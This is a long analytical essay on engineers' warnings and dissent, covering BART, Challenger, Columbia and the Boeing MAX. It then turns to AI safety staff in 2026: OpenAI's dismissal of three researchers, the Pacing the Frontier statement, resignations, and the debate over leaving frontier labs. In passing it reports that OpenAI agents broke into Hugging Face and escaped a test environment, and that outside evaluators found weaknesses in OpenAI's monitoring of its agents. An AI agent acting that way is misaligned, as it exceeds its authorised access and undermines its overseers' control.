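In the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* (2021), prosecutors alleged that Mark Forkner learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and deliberately kept it from the FAA, which then removed all mention of MCAS from its training report. He had told a colleague in a message that he had unknowingly misled regulators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes and that Boeing and FAA officials were using him as a scapegoat, according to CBS News' *Former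 Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA* (2022). The judge dismissed two of the six charges before the trial, and in March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit him of the other four. Godlewski noted in *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case* that he was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges over the MAX. Boeing had already agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department.

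The acquittal means prosecutors did not prove that Forkner intended to deceive anyone. His messages do show that he wanted the FAA to reach the conclusion that suited Boeing, and someone who wants that can overlook awkward information without committing fraud. The FAA also relied on Forkner to describe the aircraft, and he relied on engineers for his information. If his lawyers were right that those engineers had not kept him informed, even an impartial go-between might have misled the regulator. An AI company that handles all its dealings with an outside evaluator through one employee runs the same risk.

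### Codes of ethics

The professional engineers' code that Unger quotes requires an engineer to "regard his duty to the public welfare as paramount" and to notify the proper authority of dangers. The current version also puts public safety first. The BART engineers drew moral support from the code. California's society of professional engineers investigated their case and found that they had acted in the public interest. In 1978 the IEEE gave them an award with $750 each, but neither society could get them their jobs back.

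The code has limited force in large companies because most American states do not require engineers employed by manufacturers to hold a licence. It is also vague about how far engineers should pursue a warning. Boisjoly had told his managers and NASA's booster staff that the launch was dangerous, but under the code, it was unclear whether he should then have tried to reach the officials above them.

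Courts have sometimes given such codes more weight. In 1980, New Jersey's supreme court ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor who had resigned from a drug company after a dispute over a medicine she did not want to test. But it held that a professional code can in some circumstances limit an employer's right to dismiss someone.

### NASA's independent engineers

In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Warwick reported that investigators found "echoes of the Challenger accident" in NASA's culture, which had put cost and schedule ahead of safety. They recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them, according to Spaceflight Now. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under an independent authority, Mulloy could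 not have waived a launch constraint on his own project.

NASA gave this authority to selected senior engineers, who did not report to programme managers, drew their funding from a separate budget and could take safety disputes to headquarters. In 2006, a new administrator began moving the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's centres, but kept it outside the programme managers' chain of command. According to SpaceRef, the task group that checked NASA's progress before the shuttle flew again thought the agency had met the intent of the management recommendations. But seven of the group's members warned in the *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that judging the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment.

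NASA faced a test of the reform in 2024, when thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. According to The Space Review, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, told reporters he was trying to combat "organizational silence" and accepted that hearing everyone out might slow the decision. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty and the astronauts home on a SpaceX craft. Staff with doubts evidently had more influence than Thiokol's engineers did in 1986.

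Yet NASA announced in February 2026 that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during the mission and just after it. The investigators' report called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant", according to Michigan Public (2026). An independent line of authority had not kept the programme's goals out of engineering judgements. It may still have helped make the final decision safer, but there is no way to test this.

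### The 2020 aviation law

After the MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and protects their right to contact the agency directly. It also forbids supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with this work, and fines those who do. Interference includes harassment, threats, and giving these employees duties that conflict with their FAA work. The ban on conflicting duties matters because many of the staff in Boeing's survey had complained about workload and dual roles. The act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

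An expert panel set up under the act found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegation programme, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. A law can ban threats fairly easily, but it is much harder to show that a manager gave someone a slightly smaller pay rise because of an unwelcome finding.

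### Warnings that came to nothing

These cases are famous because something went wrong. Fewer people would remember the BART engineers if the Fremont train had stopped. If Challenger had reached orbit, people would probably have seen Boisjoly's objection as another case of an engineer worrying too much. By Dalal and colleagues' estimate, the chance of reaching orbit could have been as high as 87%, but a successful launch would not have made him wrong about the risk.

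Even in the well-known cases, some warnings did not predict the accident. After the conference call, McDonald also told NASA's managers about ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships would recover the boosters, but neither destroyed Challenger. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory, urged the company in 2018 to stop the MAX production line because staff were overworked and there were quality problems. The House committee found no evidence that the problems he identified contributed to either crash, so the crashes don't confirm his warning, though he may still have been right about the factory.

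In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planned launches, ten would end in disaster if they went ahead. Engineers object to eight of those ten and to 99 of the other 990. Investigators who study only the disasters will find that engineers gave warning in 80% of cases, and may conclude that managers should always listen. A manager who sees every objection will find that only 8 of 107, or about 7%, come before a disaster, and may conclude that engineers exaggerate. Both conclusions are wrong, because the right response also depends on how much worse a disaster is than a delay. Delaying a launch after every objection is worthwhile if a disaster is more than about 13 times as bad as a delay (107 ÷ 8 ≈ 13), as the loss of a crew surely is.

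Nobody knows how often engineers at BART, Thiokol or Boeing raised false alarms, or how often managers had good reason to overrule them, because inquiries seldom collect objections to projects that turned out well. A record of those objections would show both, and whether some engineers can tell serious dangers from minor ones. However, one safe result is weak evidence against a warning. The empty Starliner landed safely, but keeping the astronauts off it could still have been the right choice.

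AI companies could start such a record now. Before each release, safety researchers could write down what they think could go wrong and how likely it is, including small failures, such as users getting past a particular safeguard within a month. If about one in ten of a researcher's 10% warnings came true, managers would have good reason to take her next one seriously. The record would be weaker evidence for her estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe, since someone can predict small failures well and still misjudge a large one.

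## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs. OpenAI has not published a specific charge against any of them. The details come mostly from the researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them and from later reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

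### Jobs that required outside contact

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access, which critics thought was too little, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Korbak was METR's technical contact. The investigators needed quick answers about systems they had never seen, and a contact who sought clearance for every answer could have used up much of the six days. Korbak and colleagues say in their open letter that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies for it during the investigation. METR published its report in late August.

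Balesni also worked on the investigation, but most of the outside contact he describes concerned an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. Some designs may improve a model but make its reasoning harder for people to read. A company that gives up such designs while its rivals adopt them may fall behind, so the companies would have to accept the limit together. To negotiate that, each has to tell the others something about what it is building or would be willing to give up, and confidentiality policies exist largely to stop employees from sharing such information with rivals. Balesni says he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

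Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Wang's job seems to have depended less on outsiders, and by her account, the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her did not involve outsiders.

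### From a press leak to the dismissals

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design supposedly improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), Free Press Journal's summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. Later that month, security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood.

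Meanwhile, on 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI dismissed the three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported it the same day. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

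The three published their letter on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a statement in which OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

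On 22 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

### The charges and the answers

| Alleged conduct | Where the allegation comes from | The researchers' answer | What neither side has published |
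|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking Astra's design to The Information | Reports that the article prompted OpenAI's investigation | They were not the source and do not know who was | Any evidence about the source |
| Giving details of model designs to Greenblatt | Press reports of OpenAI's suspicions | Balesni says he never shared company intellectual property | The surviving messages, and what the deleted ones contained |
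| Communicating improperly with METR | Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | The messages OpenAI objected to, and the policies |
| Speaking too much to outside safety groups | Balesni's account of his exit call | He understood that senior people supported his work | The documents he shared, and any written approval |
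| Reading an executive's email | Wang's account of what OpenAI told her | She opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes | The access records and her requests to IT |
| Sharing a board-level memo | Rumours that reached the three | OpenAI never raised it with them | The memo, and whether OpenAI accuses anyone of sharing it |

The charge against Wang should be the easiest to check. She says that OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and that IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to show they were someone else's. OpenAI should have dated records of her requests, of when she opened the message and of when she told the executive. If those records match her account, the email would be a very weak reason to dismiss her, though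 OpenAI may have had other reasons.

Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it provided no details and put nothing in writing. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of the mishandling happened during that work.

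Reports also differ on what kind of information was involved. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, whereas Free Press Journal refers to model designs. Investigators trying to understand how agents escaped a test environment might well need to know something about the infrastructure, but giving them the design of a new model would be much harder to justify. Redwood was one of the two groups that OpenAI had let in to investigate, so we can conclude little from the fact that someone messaged Greenblatt until we know what the messages were about.

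Neither the researchers' letter nor OpenAI's public reply mentions Signal, although OpenAI's security staff had reportedly asked to see the chats weeks before the letter. Either side may have been following legal advice. METR, which could say what it received from Korbak, declined to comment to NPR. It depends on OpenAI for access, so its silence isn't evidence for either account.

### The case for OpenAI

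OpenAI had good reason to worry about security. A few weeks before the dismissals, police had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. The company's secrets would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments, and someone who steals them may look much like an employee who talks to outsiders for good reasons.

Secrecy about Astra's design may also serve safety. Korbak and colleagues say that the article in The Information undermined their work on limiting designs that make models harder to monitor. They don't explain how, but rivals who learn that such a design improves performance have more reason to copy it. An employee who leaked the design as a warning could therefore lead other companies to adopt it sooner.

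Disappearing messages make this problem worse. If an employee discusses work with an outsider in messages that then vanish, the company has only the employee's word about what they contained and cannot establish whether the employee did anything wrong. Companies that expect a government investigation must also usually preserve relevant records. In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into its safety practices. The chats took place before either action, but after the Hugging Face break-in it was easy to foresee that officials would ask questions.

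A company also needs to apply its rules consistently. If OpenAI would dismiss a salesperson for sending model designs to a friend at another organisation, it would be odd to make an exception for a safety researcher whose friend worked on safety. The researcher's motives may be better, but the company has no reliable way to check them, and the designs could spread further either way.

OpenAI may also have good reasons to say little in public. Detailed accusations could reveal the information it wants to protect, harm the three researchers' careers or lead to a lawsuit. But these reasons don't explain why it would refuse to tell Korbak privately which messages led to his dismissal.

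The law seems to favour OpenAI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right, because he did not know what the three had shared.

### The case for the researchers

OpenAI assigned Korbak to talk to METR. If it had not settled the rules when he started, it is partly responsible for his judgment of what was allowed. OpenAI says that the violations were repeated, but it has not said whether it warned any of the three after the first one. Someone who misunderstands a rule and is not warned may keep breaking it, so repeated violations could come from a single misunderstanding.

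The memo OpenAI shared also casts some doubt on its claim that the policies were clear. The research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including that OpenAI should clearly state how employees may work with outside safety groups. Both statements could be true if, for example, OpenAI clearly banned unapproved messaging apps but gave only vague guidance on what to tell an evaluator. In that case, the most important question is which rules the three broke, and OpenAI has not said.

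Changes in management may have added to the confusion. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and several other senior safety staff left that summer, and OpenAI's alignment teams were going through a messy reorganisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). An employee who relied on a manager's spoken permission might struggle to prove it after the manager left. Nobody has said that this happened to Balesni, but his defence depends on what senior people knew and approved.

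Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage useful conversations. Most OpenAI employees haven't seen the evidence and know only that three colleagues who worked on safety, at least two of them in close contact with outsiders, suddenly lost their jobs. A cautious employee might stop answering METR's questions, even those she is free to answer. Wang wrote that the lesson for those still at OpenAI was that they "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing the rules on outside contact, without discussing the three cases.

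Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but his argument has merit. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged violations, chose the punishment, and decided how much to tell the public. Employers ordinarily do all of this, but it matters more here because outside evaluators rely on the employees OpenAI is judging.

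### Was the reason a pretext?

Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", meaning that OpenAI's stated reason was not its real one. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. This suggests a possible motive for the dismissals but does not show that OpenAI acted on it.

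The petition counts somewhat against Balesni's theory. It had 394 signatures from employees calling for a slower pace, so OpenAI clearly did not dismiss everyone who was outspoken about safety. But a company that wanted to frighten critics would need to dismiss only a few prominent ones.

A pretext can also rest on a real violation. Suppose many OpenAI employees discussed work with outsiders on Signal, and the company usually just told them to stop. If it dismissed only those who had criticised it, its enforcement of the rule would still be a pretext. The charge of pretext would be much weaker if it had dismissed people with no interest in safety for the same conduct. OpenAI could let someone independent compare its treatment of the three researchers with its treatment of other employees, and publish the result without revealing any model designs.

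### Ambiguity, distrust or misconduct

Parts of the case fit role ambiguity well. OpenAI was inventing its procedures during the investigation, and Korbak says that he tried to follow them as they stood. However, someone who had deliberately broken a clear rule would also have reason to call it unclear afterwards, so what the three did at the time is better evidence. Emails in which Balesni sought advice about particular documents would support his account, because people who are unsure tend to ask. The disappearing messages may be a sign of concealment, which is more likely when people know they are breaking a rule. But some people turn on that setting for all their chats, so it would help to know whether the three also used it with friends and family.

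The researchers' account also fits J. Stacy Adams's cycle of distrust, which starts when colleagues notice a go-between's closeness to outsiders. Speaking to outside safety organisations was part of what made Balesni useful, but he says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was doing it too much.

But OpenAI would probably have investigated the same people even if there had been no such cycle and nobody had resented their outside friendships. After a leak about Astra's reasoning, any competent investigator would start with employees who knew about it and talked to outsiders. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was discussing monitorability with other companies.

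Searching their phones would also tend to turn up violations unrelated to the leak, because employees who exchange more messages with outsiders have more chances to write something careless. If each message has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, someone who sends 200 has about an 87% chance of breaking a rule at least once (1 − .99²⁰⁰), compared with about 5% for someone who sends five. Investigators who check only the first employee's phone could wrongly conclude that boundary spanners are unusually careless. This doesn't excuse a serious leak, but it is a reason to distinguish a careless message from a deliberate disclosure.

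OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays his claim that the company asked him about his team's "loyalty" before firing him. The two episodes could mean that OpenAI uses its rules on leaks against inconvenient safety staff, or that safety staff share more with outsiders than other employees do. Either way, OpenAI had two years to write clearer rules on what staff may show to outside researchers, and its safety staff knew that sharing a document could get them fired.

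The OpenAI case differs from that of the three engineers at BART, who secretly took their criticisms to a board member and denied it when their managers asked. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to talk to METR. Later investigations broadly supported the BART engineers' criticisms, but nobody independent has published findings on the OpenAI dismissals. An accident with one of OpenAI's models would not show whether Korbak had followed the company's information policies.

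Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". This description fits OpenAI's account better than the researchers' own. The three would be whistleblowers if they had gone beyond their permission to reveal a danger, but they deny going beyond it. If they shared only what their jobs allowed, they disclosed nothing that the company was trying to hide. Nolan also pointed out that there was no clear link between what they allegedly shared and the agent hacks that OpenAI had been slow to disclose.

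The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut back METR's access. By late October, METR had published weaknesses that it and Redwood had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the weaknesses affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this. The testing had ended on 11 August, well before the dismissals, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI treated evaluators afterwards. OpenAI also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Such contracts can guarantee access to logs and models, but assessors will still need employees willing to explain them.

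## Public statements, resignations and the dispute over staying

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, who left at the same time, had led its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Later that month, Leike joined Anthropic, another frontier AI company, to do similar work, so he presumably still thought that safety research inside such a company was worth doing. By the autumn of 2026, some prominent people were telling researchers like him to leave these companies altogether.

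### Signing alongside the executives

Far more employees signed a public statement with their leaders in 2026 than publicly criticised their company or left in protest. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, published in late July, warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It said that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

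*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures in an early version and 1,386 by mid-September. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Leike also signed, as an Anthropic employee.

Safety researchers who signed did not have to choose between their employer and their field, because leaders in both were asking for the same thing. The wording made this easier, since it did not ask any company to slow down at the time or specify what should trigger a slowdown or who should decide on it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it. In 2025 interviews, Field and colleagues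 had likewise found more agreement on transparency than on firm limits.

The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of widespread worry, but it only weakly suggests that the signers would accept a slower pace at their own company while its rivals sped ahead. Some went further in their attached personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which no one is willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Sutskever supported the idea but warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

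### Warnings from people who kept their jobs

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Two colleagues who were staying at the company publicly agreed with part of what he said. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that other researchers had quit with similar warnings, but that this time current employees had supported the warning.

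Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour, and that companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

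Some executives had doubts too. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that a few hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

Hubinger and Marks used voice in Hirschman's sense, and Hubinger also defended his employer's intentions. He had apparently been outspoken for some time. In *safety researchers should take public stance*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant cited him as evidence that Anthropic staff could speak out and keep their jobs.

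Anthropic may find these warnings fairly easy to tolerate. If AI could kill everyone, it seems better for careful people to build it first, and that is roughly why Anthropic exists. A public demand that the company cancel its next model, or the release of an unpublished result, would be harder to tolerate. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Hubinger and Marks gave their opinions of the danger and of the field's progress, whereas OpenAI says it dismissed its three safety researchers for how they handled information. An employee who sees what happened to all five could reasonably conclude that general warnings are safer than specific facts, even though outsiders may find the facts more useful.

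Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though nobody has surveyed Anthropic's staff to check. If he is right, the people with the most invested in the company are not protecting themselves by denying the danger. Any bias would more likely affect how they get from believing that AI is dangerous to concluding that their own company should be the one to build it.

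### Four resignations

Four people who left in the second half of 2026 explained themselves in public, but only two of them had worked on safety.

Joe Benton was on Anthropic's safety team until late August. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and he thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. He would count holding AI progress at its current speed as a win. He thinks researchers can build the technical mechanisms for this, but that governments lack the will and that companies that agreed to joint restraint could face antitrust claims. He doubts that the political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He chose METR to show that independent checks are possible.

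Benton's move to METR resolved the conflict between his two roles, because being candid about a company's model is part of his job there. But METR still depends on the companies for access, and he can no longer see Anthropic's unreleased models every day.

After resigning from OpenAI, where he was in charge of the safety team's transparency work, David Robinson argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He called OpenAI's culture "broken", and the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026). In the United States, a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and the regulator keeps its own inspectors on site. If AI companies worked the same way, their safety reports would go to someone with the power to shut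 the operation down, much as drug-safety reports already do.

Coxon's resignation got by far the most attention, but he was not a safety researcher. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of its general knowledge from enormous amounts of data. His conflict was therefore between his work and his own values, not between a duty to find dangers and a duty to his employer. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his post, in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood them well but believed no one else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to build superintelligence themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, and thought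 that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon left about two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The timing supports his claim that he has nothing to gain from the company's success, and makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. It does not make his forecast more accurate, because people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief.

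Shaya Zarkesh did not work on safety either. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left in about August 2026 and published his reasons that November in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which describes a gradual change in the company's strategy. At first, Anthropic was unsure whether it should work on making AI more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

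Zarkesh credits Anthropic, his former employer, with letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next big pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He also believes that its leaders sincerely want to do good. But he thinks the company has accelerated the race overall, and that its distrust of OpenAI and China has made cooperation harder.

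Some resignation letters give little detail. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in early 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that he had only wanted to say an honest goodbye before a period of quiet, and had not expected so many people to share it. Someone who resigns without listing grievances may be protecting colleagues or secrets, or may have none, and readers cannot tell which.

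### The case for leaving

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He called this motivated reasoning, meaning he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

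Bengio accepted that insiders have reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources, but argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough. He rejected the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, along with each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time. He ended by inviting people to join the independent effort to build safe AI, including LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

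Bengio was recruiting, which a sceptical reader might take into account. His offer also makes the appeal more practical, because a researcher who leaves needs somewhere to go. But someone who studies how a company's newest agents behave inside its own systems may have no equivalent work at LawZero.

Some critics say that safety work helps companies ship dangerous products sooner. Bengio instead wrote that safety efforts "sometimes conflict" with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Both can happen. Safety work first held back OpenAI's model for long-running tasks, then helped return it to use. Nolan reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have denied that safety and capability inherently conflict, pointing out that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time.

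Whether such work reduces the total danger depends on what the company does with it. Suppose a model release has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and better monitoring cuts this to 1%. If the company makes the same number of releases, the researcher has halved the risk. But if the monitoring makes managers confident enough to release two models in the time they would have taken to release one, the risk is about the same as it was without her work. If they release three, the chance of at least one accident rises to 1 − .99³, or about 3%. The researcher can count the releases, but it is much harder for her to find out how many there would have been without her.

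Critics also object to the impression safety researchers give. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant who had written a book in favour of a global ban argued that companies use alignment research as a main excuse for continuing very risky work. He said that listeners may think the scientists have things under control if a company's researchers discuss their hopes for alignment on podcasts but never mention that they would prefer everyone to stop. He would rather researchers with that preference resigned and gave it as their reason. He said Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 had made it easier for others to speak.

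### How motivated reasoning could work at a careful company

Zarkesh describes the bias more specifically than Bengio does. Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by saying that it trusts itself more than its competitors. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI, they would have less reason to race against it, and would have to ask whether their own work had done harm. This gives them a motive to think badly of OpenAI, and the motive is strongest in people who see themselves as altruists. Zarkesh says he did not realize how much he had reasoned this way until he left.

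This fits the experiments in which people interpreted evidence in favour of their own side, and it suggests that unselfish people do this too. It also explains how a researcher could be frank about the danger, as Hubinger and Marks were, and still be biased about who should control the technology. But Zarkesh now has his decision to leave to justify, and he is surrounded by the views of a new group of people. In the three months after he resigned, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. Nothing in his account shows which of his two opinions of OpenAI was more accurate.

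Critics cannot settle the dispute over staying by pointing out that someone has a motive. In the LessWrong discussion, a Google DeepMind safety researcher asked readers not to conclude that he was corrupt without first considering that he might simply disagree with them.

The gradual change that Zarkesh describes resembles Vaughan's account of the Challenger launches, in which each decision looked reasonable given the one before. A new employee could guard against this by listing what would make her resign and giving the list to a friend outside the company. If someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 had written "it abandons its promise to pause", she would later have had to explain to her friend why that no longer mattered. She might have had a good explanation, since circumstances change, but she would have noticed that she needed one.

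### The case for staying

Among researchers who stayed, the same DeepMind researcher gave one of the fuller defences of doing so. He believed his work there was good for the world, both through the research itself and through pushing the company to be safer in particular ways. He thought a ban on superintelligence was politically unrealistic, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every plan under the current approach was doomed. He expected that if he publicly called for a shutdown, either nobody would notice or colleagues would notice and he would lose some of his influence with them.

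He also thought critics read too much into a company's media rules. In a large company, the press office tries to avoid bad headlines, while other groups choose training methods, handle security or decide what the company asks of governments. A researcher may have to be careful on a podcast and still persuade an engineering team to use a safer technique. He admitted that his caution could mislead people who heard him in an interview, because they might assume he was saying everything he thought.

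His critic replied that if a company won't let its safety staff state a view that many leading scientists share, it probably won't listen to them on harder questions either. The DeepMind researcher preferred internal memos and discussions to public statements for changing the company's culture, and the critic agreed that brave internal efforts might do even more good. They still disagreed about how much a public statement would add. The DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees could be persuaded to say that everyone, including their own employer, should shut down. A year later, more than a thousand signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but it made a far milder request, so his guess may still have been right.

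An Anthropic capabilities researcher in the discussion thought that a global halt lasting decades would probably be better than the current course, but defended working at Anthropic on the grounds that it was valuable for that company in particular to have more influence. The researcher saw the resulting acceleration of AI development as a downside, and would probably have quit if many people at other companies had felt the same way and been ready to act on it. If everyone at every company waits for the others, nobody stops, even if most would prefer to. *Pacing the Frontier* was an attempt to solve this problem by asking governments to help everyone slow down together.

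Joe Carlsmith, who had spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and written at length about how AI systems might seek power, chose to join Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains that he would help design the character of the company's model, Claude. Outsiders can only criticise such design decisions. Carlsmith showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but stated that he spoke only for himself.

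### The argument over "Plan C"

Nobody who stayed at a frontier company seems to have published a direct reply to Bengio by early December 2026. The closest was *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander defended other people's choice to stay. He opposed what he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies must stop even if others continue, and that concerned employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if their company is better than its competitors.

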